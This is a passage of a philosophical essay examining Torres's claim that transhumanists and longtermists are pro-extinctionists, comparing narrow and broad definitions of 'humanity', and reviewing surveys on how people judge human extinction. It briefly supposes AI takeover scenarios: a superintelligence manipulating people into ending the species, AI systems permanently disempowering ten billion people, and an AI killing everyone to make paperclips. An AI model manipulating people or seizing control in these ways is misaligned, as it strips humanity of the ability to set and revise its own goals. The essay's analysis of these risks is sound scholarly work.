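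Chin and colleagues argue that an entity that ceases to exist has completely lost the ability to set goals. Extinction is therefore an extreme loss of control, though most losses of control are less severe. They also consider AI successionism a danger to humanity's ability to set goals, because an ideology could lead people to give that ability up. If people everywhere freely chose to hand their decisions to AI permanently, humanity would have achieved a goal it set but still lost control, because control requires being able to change one's goals later.

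Torres describes a similar case, in which a superintelligence persuades everyone that having children is wrong and the species dies out over 120 years. Equivalence theorists would presumably not object if the AI used only good arguments and coerced nobody. But people may find it hard to tell good arguments from manipulation when the AI is far cleverer than they are. If the AI did manipulate them, they lost control of their goals long before the last of them died.

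### People who survive without agency

Suppose that in the year 2200 ten billion people live long and comfortable lives. AI systems run the economy, write the laws and decide where civilization is heading. People still vote, but their votes affect nothing, and they have no realistic way to change this. The table compares this outcome with three others. The last column assumes that moral status requires consciousness.

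| Outcome | Torres's types | *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Greaves and MacAskill's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI that feels nothing kills everyone and makes paperclips | Terminal and normative | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Conscious machines with a moral status like ours outlive us | Terminal | Human extinction, though perhaps not an existential catastrophe | No extinction, if the machines are our descendants |
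| A few million people survive but can never rebuild | None | Irreversible collapse | No extinction |
| Ten billion people prosper without any influence | None | Permanent disempowerment | No extinction |

None of Torres's six types fits the people of 2200, because *Homo sapiens* still exists. Normative extinction comes closest, since these people have lost something they arguably ought to have. Mantella's looser use of the term could cover the case.

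If AI systems took our place in making the decisions that matter most, we could say that they had succeeded us while we were still alive, as a new king succeeds one who has abdicated. Torres's types don't cover this case because they are all types of extinction, and we would have successors without having gone extinct.

Torres, who doubts that humans and posthumans could coexist, might reply that the situation would not last. If the AI systems eventually eliminated us, the people of 2200 would be at an early stage of Going Extinct, though they could not be sure of it. If the systems took good care of people for as long as the Earth remained habitable, disempowerment would have been permanent, not a step towards extinction.

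The people of 2200 have the bodies, reason and culture that Finneron-Burns requires, so on her view humanity survives unless flourishing requires some say in the future. The case is easier for Bostrom, who could call it a flawed realization of humanity's potential without claiming that humanity had died out.

It seems reasonable to leave this outcome out of a list of extinctions, since ten billion people are alive in it. But it is also one of the main dangers of AI, so Torres's types alone are not enough to describe those dangers.

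Under Greaves and MacAskill's broad definition, the ruling AI systems are human if they are our descendants and have a moral status comparable to ours. In that case, power has passed from some humans to others, as it does from one generation to the next, and humanity still decides its own future. Only someone who uses "human" more narrowly can say that humanity has lost its agency. If moral status requires consciousness and nobody can tell whether the systems are conscious, nobody who uses the broad definition can tell whether humanity is still in charge.

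## Whether transhumanists and longtermists are pro-extinctionists

People who disagree about who counts as human can also disagree about who favors human extinction. Torres calls transhumanists and longtermists pro-extinctionists, that is, people who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Torres concedes that many of them would vehemently reject the label, since they say they care deeply about preventing human extinction. The accusation has reached a wide audience. In the magazine Jacobin, the introduction to Torres's *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* attributes "human extinctionist preferences" to many leaders of Silicon Valley.

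We can set out the charge as an argument:

1. Humanity is *Homo sapiens*.
2. Transhumanists and longtermists want, or would accept, a future in which posthumans exist and *Homo sapiens* does not.
3. Anyone who wants or would accept a future without humanity is a pro-extinctionist.
4. Therefore, transhumanists and longtermists are pro-extinctionists.

Anyone who uses the broad definition will reject premise 1. Premise 2 is about a large and varied group of people, so it needs evidence about what they believe. Premise 3 looks too strong, because a person can accept an outcome without thinking it better. Torres's own definitions don't cover someone who would merely accept extinction. In the article on superintelligence, Torres defines pro-extinctionism as the view that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, and in the article for doctors, as the view that our species should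 go extinct.

In these two 2025 journal articles, Torres makes the label depend on premise 1. In the article for doctors, Torres applies the label to leading transhumanists and longtermists if humanity means our species, and a footnote in the other article attaches the same condition. In a Truthdig article from the same year, Torres drops the condition and describes the same people as "no less set on eliminating our species" than activists who want to end all life. The phrase "our species" shows which definition Torres has in mind, but Torres doesn't tell Truthdig's readers that someone who defines humanity differently could reasonably refuse the label.

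Even the conditional version of the label relies on Torres's forecast that *Homo sapiens* "would likely not survive" in a world run by posthumans. People who hope for posthumans may not expect that.

### Three positions on human extinction

Torres calls the study of whether our extinction would be good or bad "existential ethics", and sorts the answers into equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views. A simple formula shows how they differ. Let D be the badness of the suffering and early deaths involved in Going Extinct, and let F be any further badness in Being Extinct. The total badness of our extinction is then

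D + F.

Equivalence theorists set F at zero, further-loss theorists think it is positive, and pro-extinctionists think it is negative.

Torres imagines a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. Almost everyone, including most pro-extinctionists, would agree that it gets worse with each death. The three positions disagree about what happens when the last person dies. Equivalence theorists think the badness stops rising, further-loss theorists think it rises sharply, and pro-extinctionists think things start to improve.

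A pro-extinctionist can therefore be horrified by that week. If D is 100 and F is −30, the catastrophe is still bad overall. If everybody had freely stopped having children instead, D might be close to zero, and the same person would welcome the result. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it wrong to have children, distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement's motto is "May we live long and die out". But some groups, such as the Gaia Liberation Front, call for killing everyone.

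Pro-extinctionists give several reasons for thinking F is negative. Some, like the nineteenth-century German philosopher Philipp Mainländer, think existence is bad by its nature. Others point to how bad life happens to be for many people. Torres mentions some 735 million malnourished people and an estimated 50 million in modern slavery. Radical environmentalists are more concerned about what we do to other species. None of them has to think that a world without people would be good. The philosopher Simon Knutsson considers an empty world the best possible one, but declines to call it good.

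The value of F can also depend on what comes after us, which is why the same longtermist can seem to be both a further-loss theorist and a pro-extinctionist. The table uses the narrow definition and does not cover how *Homo sapiens* ends.

| View | F if nobody succeeds us | F if flourishing posthumans succeed us |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence views | Zero | Zero |
| Finneron-Burns | Positive | Positive |
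| A longtermist who doesn't mind which species flourishes | Enormous | Zero |
| Shiller | Enormous | Negative |
| Environmental pro-extinctionists | Negative | About zero, if posthumans do as much damage as we do |

Most longtermist writing about extinction concerns the kind in the middle column, which longtermists are among the people most opposed to. Torres's charge concerns the right-hand column, which doesn't describe human extinction on the broad definition, provided the posthumans meet any conditions that definition sets.

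### Two kinds of pro-extinctionism

In Truthdig, Torres distinguishes pro-extinctionists who want final extinction from those who want terminal extinction without final extinction. Benatar, the environmentalists and the efilists belong to the first group. Efilism, which takes its name from "life" spelled backwards, has perhaps a few hundred adherents. They rely on negative utilitarianism, the theory that our only moral duty is to minimise suffering, and conclude that it would be best if nothing were alive to suffer. Torres begins the article with an efilist who bombed a fertility clinic in California in 2025, killing himself and injuring four other people.

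People who want final extinction need not oppose technology. Eduard von Hartmann, another German pessimist of the nineteenth century, wanted science and civilization to advance until somebody discovered how to end all life in the universe, though he did not know how this would work.

The other group wants posthumans to replace us, and would regard final extinction as a tragedy. According to Torres, both groups are pro-extinctionist because neither has a place for *Homo sapiens* in its preferred future. The similarity is real but easy to overstate. Shiller would presumably rank a world of flourishing machines first, the present world second and an empty planet last. An environmentalist who wants us to die out for the sake of other species might rank a planet without people first, the present world second, and posthumans who plunder one planet after another last. Both would then rank the present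 world second, so each group would have reason to side with ordinary defenders of humanity against the other.

### Whether indifference comes to the same thing

Torres recognises that many of those accused of pro-extinctionism never call for our extinction. Ord, for instance, writes that reaching our full potential would probably involve our being "transformed into something beyond the humanity of today", but he does not add that our species should then die out. Torres uses the term "extinction neutralists" for people who are indifferent to whether *Homo sapiens* survives once posthumans exist. Torres places nearly all transhumanists, longtermists and members of the related movements between neutralism and outright pro-extinctionism.

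Torres then claims that neutralism is "essentially indistinguishable from pro-extinctionism in practice". This claim relies on Torres's prediction that humans and posthumans could not live side by side. If the prediction is correct, neutralists who help to create posthumans will help to cause human extinction, even if they don't want it.

This is correct for one sort of neutralist. Suppose that the resources needed to keep a human population alive would produce 10 units of well-being if humans used them, and 1,000 if posthumans did. Let s be any extra value in the survival of *Homo sapiens*. Someone who wants as much value as possible will keep the humans only if

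10 + s > 1,000.

A neutralist sets s at zero and so must conclude that humans should be replaced. Someone who is indifferent to our species, is committed to maximising well-being and believes that posthumans would use resources better therefore reaches a conclusion very close to Shiller's.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the commitment to maximising. A neutralist might think that people have a right to go on living and to have children, however much happiness somebody else could produce with their land. They would see nothing special in the survival of *Homo sapiens*, but would still oppose every policy that forced it to end. Similarly, plenty of people don't mind whether a language survives, but would object strongly to a government that stopped families from speaking it.

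It is hard to say how many longtermists are strict maximisers. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan describes a habit among effective altruists and longtermists of "getting off the crazy train". They follow an argument part of the way, then stop before it would require them to do something terrible. Large effective altruist funders also generally divide their money between causes that help people now and causes that mainly help future people, which a single-minded maximiser might not do. Brennan admits that nobody has found a principled place to stop. The habit offers some reassurance about how today's longtermists will behave, but less about machines that somebody might build to maximise value without it.

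### Wanting, permitting and predicting

Predicting the end of *Homo sapiens*, allowing it and wanting it are different positions, and one word should not cover all three. A doctor may similarly predict that a patient will die, let the patient refuse treatment, or want the patient dead.

Shiller argues that we should bring about human extinction. Bostrom permits it, because he thinks that our descendants could stop being *Homo sapiens* without any catastrophe. Yudkowsky predicts that a superintelligence built in the near future would kill everyone, and he wants people to stop trying to build one. Only Shiller's position fits Torres's definition of pro-extinctionism without further argument. Someone who permits an outcome may come to want it if it also saves resources, as in the calculation above, but a person can predict an outcome without welcoming it.

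Torres sometimes describes other people's views by adding Torres's own predictions to them. Ord hopes for posthumans, and Torres predicts that posthumans would eliminate us, so Torres describes Ord as promoting a worldview in which we would almost certainly die out. This could be true, but Ord might want posthumans only if they would let other people live in peace.

The same method would produce unfair labels for Torres. Brennan quotes an article in which Torres recommended that we "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan replies that ending economic growth and all attempts to control nature, which Torres has also called for, would kill premature babies in intensive care and people who depend on ventilators. Brennan allows that Torres may have phrased the proposals too strongly. Even if Brennan is right about the consequences, it would be absurd to say that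 Torres favours infant deaths, because what a person hopes for can differ from the probable results of acting on that hope.

Torres could make the more modest charge that people who want to create posthumans are being reckless with everyone else's lives. If Torres is right about how posthumans would behave, this charge would be among the most serious possible. It would also apply to people who sincerely want *Homo sapiens* to survive.

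### Two replies

Brennan's essay bears directly on premise 2, though it does not discuss the word "pro-extinctionist". Brennan thinks Torres confuses people's beliefs with the assumptions behind their conversations. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths. They can argue with each other because they share some assumptions, such as that AI will shape the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Similarly, Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should elect their leaders, but we can't work out a senator's views on taxation from that.

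Brennan adds that an effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, and that many people who work on AI have never heard of the movements on Torres's list. So we can learn little about someone who works on AI safety from evidence about Shiller or Moravec. Torres, however, infers from a few prominent people that pro-extinctionism is "closer to the mainstream" in Silicon Valley than to the fringe. Powerful people matter even when there are few of them, but their views can't establish what a whole movement wants.

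According to Brennan, the real disagreement between Torres and the movements is about what a utopia should look like. Torres could agree, since whether the best future includes any *Homo sapiens* is an important part of that question. Brennan's point about shared assumptions weakens the claim that nearly everyone in these movements imagines a utopia without *Homo sapiens*, but it doesn't defend those who do.

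A more direct reply comes from the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, a review of two books critical of transhumanism, by Adam Kirsch and Adam Becker. He is answering them rather than Torres. But much like Torres, Kirsch groups transhumanists with environmentalists who would like people to disappear, and Torres borrows Kirsch's phrase "revolt against humanity". Ćirković thinks it is wrong to treat transhumanists and these environmentalists as alike. He pictures humanism, transhumanism and antihumanism as the corners of a triangle, with the first two close together and the third far from both.

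Ćirković argues mainly from biology that new forms of life do not have to extinguish old ones. Microbes that live without oxygen survived the appearance of microbes that use it, bacteria found new places to live when more complex cells evolved, and birds flourished alongside mammals. He infers that posthumans could arise without *Homo sapiens* dying out, and says that most actual transhumanists do not see our extinction as "necessary, unavoidable or desirable".

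This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that replacement follows automatically from progress, but it is a weak forecast. All of his examples are very large groups, which can survive while many of their species vanish. Birds survived the rise of mammals, for example, but the dodo died out after humans arrived. *Homo sapiens* is a single species, and posthumans might want the same land and energy we do. Our own genus is a discouraging precedent, since we are the only species of *Homo* left.

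He also cites no survey for his statement about what most transhumanists want, and he defines transhumanism as any thought or action which assumes that we can rationally improve the human condition by solving problems. A doctor who vaccinates children would probably count as a transhumanist under that definition. Most transhumanists in this sense surely don't want *Homo sapiens* to disappear, but Torres's charge concerns a much smaller group.

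Ćirković also insists that "disappear" should mean vanishing without a trace, not turning into something better that keeps all human values and knowledge. He is close to adopting the broad definition. Someone who uses the narrow definition can accept his description of such a future and still say that *Homo sapiens* has gone extinct.

### How writers on AI risk define extinction

Torres also charges that these movements use the word "extinction" misleadingly. Torres writes in Truthdig that when they warn about human extinction, they mean final extinction, while the public takes them to mean the end of our species. If Torres is right, texts by effective altruists and AI safety researchers should use "extinction" to mean final extinction.

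Some of these texts, such as the EA Forum's entry on human extinction, use the ordinary, narrow definition of "humanity". The entry also lists extinction as one of Ord's main types of existential catastrophe, without mentioning that Ord's "humanity" can include other kinds of beings. A reader who went from the entry to Ord's book would therefore move from the narrow definition to the broad one without warning. This inconsistency seems more careless than deliberate.

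Critch and Krueger (2020) chose human survival as the topic of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a report for AI researchers, partly because survival is concrete and easy to agree on. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of humans could stop it. They call a prepotent technology "misaligned" if it would create conditions in which "the human species is unable to survive".

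The conditions Critch and Krueger have in mind include oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a suitable temperature, which human bodies need and software could do without. Yet they also ask whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations of human minds continued to operate. They leave the question open because they suspect that the answer makes little difference to most current safety research. They are probably right about research on stopping an AI from poisoning the atmosphere, but a researcher helping to plan a world of uploads can't postpone the question.

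Surveys of experts tend to mention the species too. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe "disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among 1,321 respondents was 5 per cent. The question doesn't define extinction, but readers will naturally think of *Homo sapiens*.

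Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill do use broader definitions, but they don't seem to be hiding them. Bostrom argues for his in the body of a paper, and Greaves and MacAskill state theirs in a footnote. Still, this does little to inform the public, because hardly anyone who hears a warning about extinction on the news will look up the footnotes to a paper on longtermism.

### Whether the word misleads people

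Torres describes two linguistic tricks. One is to count posthumans as human, and the other is to worry only about final extinction. People who use the first don't need the second, because once posthumans count as human, there is no reason to also change the meaning of "extinction".

The claim that longtermists care only about final extinction is also inaccurate. If an unfeeling AI killed everyone to make paperclips, our extinction would not be final, but Bostrom and almost all other longtermists would still call it an existential catastrophe. Longtermists also fear normative extinction, though they seldom use the term.

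Whether the ambiguity does harm depends on what someone is asking the public to support. Suppose a charity raises money to prevent human extinction and spends it on detecting pandemics early. The donors get what they expected, whichever definition the staff prefer, because a pandemic that killed everyone tomorrow would be extinction under both definitions. As Ćirković points out, nobody's preferred future can happen unless we survive the dangers that come before it. But if the charity spent the money on building conscious machines to replace us, and described this as securing humanity's survival, the donors would have good reason to complain.

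Torres's charge is therefore strongest against promises about the long-term future and weakest against warnings about disasters. To show that anyone is being "sneaky", Torres would also need evidence that they know how the public understands the word and are taking advantage of it. Torres gives examples of people who use unusual definitions, but no evidence of that intention.

### What surveys have asked the public

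*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) was the first study of how ordinary people judge the badness of human extinction. Of 183 Americans surveyed, 78 per cent considered extinction bad. The researchers then gave 1,251 British participants a version of Parfit's test. One group compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Of the 213 people in that group who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23 per cent thought that the larger difference was between the two catastrophes.

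It is tempting to conclude that the other 77 per cent hold equivalence views, but the test can't show that. Let d be the badness of killing 1 per cent of humanity, and assume that each further 1 per cent is just as bad. The difference between no catastrophe and the smaller one is 80d, and the difference between the two catastrophes is 20d + F. The second is larger only if

F > 60d.

Someone who sets F at 50d thinks Being Extinct is as bad as the deaths of half the people on Earth, but would give the same answer as an equivalence theorist.

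The answers also changed a great deal with the description. When the catastrophes made people sterile instead of killing them, the share of British participants who saw the larger difference between 80 and 100 per cent rose to 47 per cent. When the researchers added that survivors would eventually enjoy a future better than today in every conceivable way, it rose to 77 per cent. In a small sample of people devoted to reducing existential risk, recruited mainly through effective altruist channels, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking saw the larger difference between 80 and 100 per cent without being told about such a future.

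This suggests that Torres is right about one difference between the public and the movements. People who work on existential risk are much more likely than the public to think that the worst thing about extinction is the loss of the future. That doesn't show that they would be happy for someone else to have that future.

More recently, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026).

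| Sample | Bad | Neither good nor bad | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 185 people | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, 143 people | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, 251 people | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

The people who answered "good" are probably pro-extinctionists of some sort. Some of those who answered "neither" may be too, since a person can share Knutsson's view that an empty world would be better, though not good.

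In the second American survey, the researchers explained that extinction meant that "no human being will ever live anymore". This matches terminal extinction, because it concerns human beings and lasts forever, with no mention of successors. Most participants imagined a catastrophe that caused great suffering and killed everyone, as Torres would expect. One of the reasons they endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad was the loss of all human progress, much of which successors might preserve. Another was our duty to protect future generations, and people could disagree about whether a generation of machines would count.

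Schubert and colleagues came close to separating these ideas. But in the version with the wonderful future, they told participants that extinction would mean both the end of all humans and the permanent loss of human knowledge and culture. A participant who found this terrible might have been reacting to the loss of the people, the culture or both.

Neither study included a question about a world where *Homo sapiens* is gone and conscious machines carry on its science and art. Researchers could describe such a world to people and ask whether humanity is extinct in it and, separately, whether that would be bad. Answers to the first question would test Torres's claim about what most people mean by "extinction", and answers to the second would show how many people share Torres's dislike of replacement.

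### Thiel, Yudkowsky and Torres

In a 2025 interview for the New York Times, the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. As Torres quotes the exchange, Thiel hesitated, said he didn't know and added that the question implied many others. Douthat then asked whether the human race *should* survive, and Thiel said yes.

Thiel's hesitation was startling, but Douthat had just been talking about successor species and the merging of minds with machines. Someone thinking of those possibilities might reasonably wonder what "the human race" included. Thiel then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. When uploading came up, he said he would rather keep his body than have a computer program that simulated him.

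Torres calls Thiel's view pro-extinctionist because such changes would create a new species that takes over. Thiel's remarks don't show that his view is pro-extinctionist. A man with an artificial heart is still a member of *Homo sapiens*, and his children don't inherit the artificial heart. *Homo sapiens* might end if the changes were heritable and everyone made them, but someone who wants people to be able to change can still let them refuse.

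Yudkowsky is willing to sacrifice humanity if nothing else would produce caring and happy superintelligences, which suggests that he would rather they replace us than that we survive without them. But he might prefer a world with both to either outcome. Similarly, a parent who would die to save a child doesn't want to die. The comparison is not entirely comforting, because the parent offers only one life, while Yudkowsky's hypothetical choice would kill billions of people who hadn't agreed to it.

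In a note to the article on superintelligence, Torres denies being a pro-extinctionist but expresses some sympathy for all three main arguments for pro-extinctionism. The denial is fair, because Torres leans towards equivalence views, according to which Being Extinct is neither better nor worse than existing.

But this also means that a strict equivalence theorist is neutral about whether *Homo sapiens* exists. If everyone freely stopped having children, they would have no objection in principle, whereas most longtermists would be appalled. Torres can't treat neutrality as disguised pro-extinctionism without explaining why the same charge doesn't apply to equivalence theorists. One answer is that Torres opposes projects that might kill people against their will. Another is that Torres is an equivalence theorist only "with some qualifications", and writes in Truthdig that our species should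 survive and flourish. Both answers are reasonable, but a longtermist who was neutral about *Homo sapiens* could also give the first.

The following table applies Torres's definition of pro-extinctionism as the view that Being Extinct is better than continuing to exist. The last column assumes that the successors each person has in mind would meet the conditions of the broad definition.

| Person | Attitude to the end of *Homo sapiens* | Pro-extinctionist on the narrow definition? | On the broad definition? |
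|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Predicts it and welcomes it | Yes, if machines succeed us | No |
| Shiller | Argues that we should bring it about | Yes, if we take his conclusion at face value | No |
| Bostrom | Permits it, and thinks it could be desirable | Not in general; it depends on what replaces us | No |
| Ord | Expects us to be transformed if we reach our potential | Not shown | No |
| Thiel | Wants radical changes to the body, and says the human race should survive | Not shown | No |
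| Yudkowsky | Predicts it if we build superintelligence soon, and tries to prevent it | Only in a hypothetical choice | No |
| Torres | Opposes any route that involves suffering or involuntary early death | No | No |
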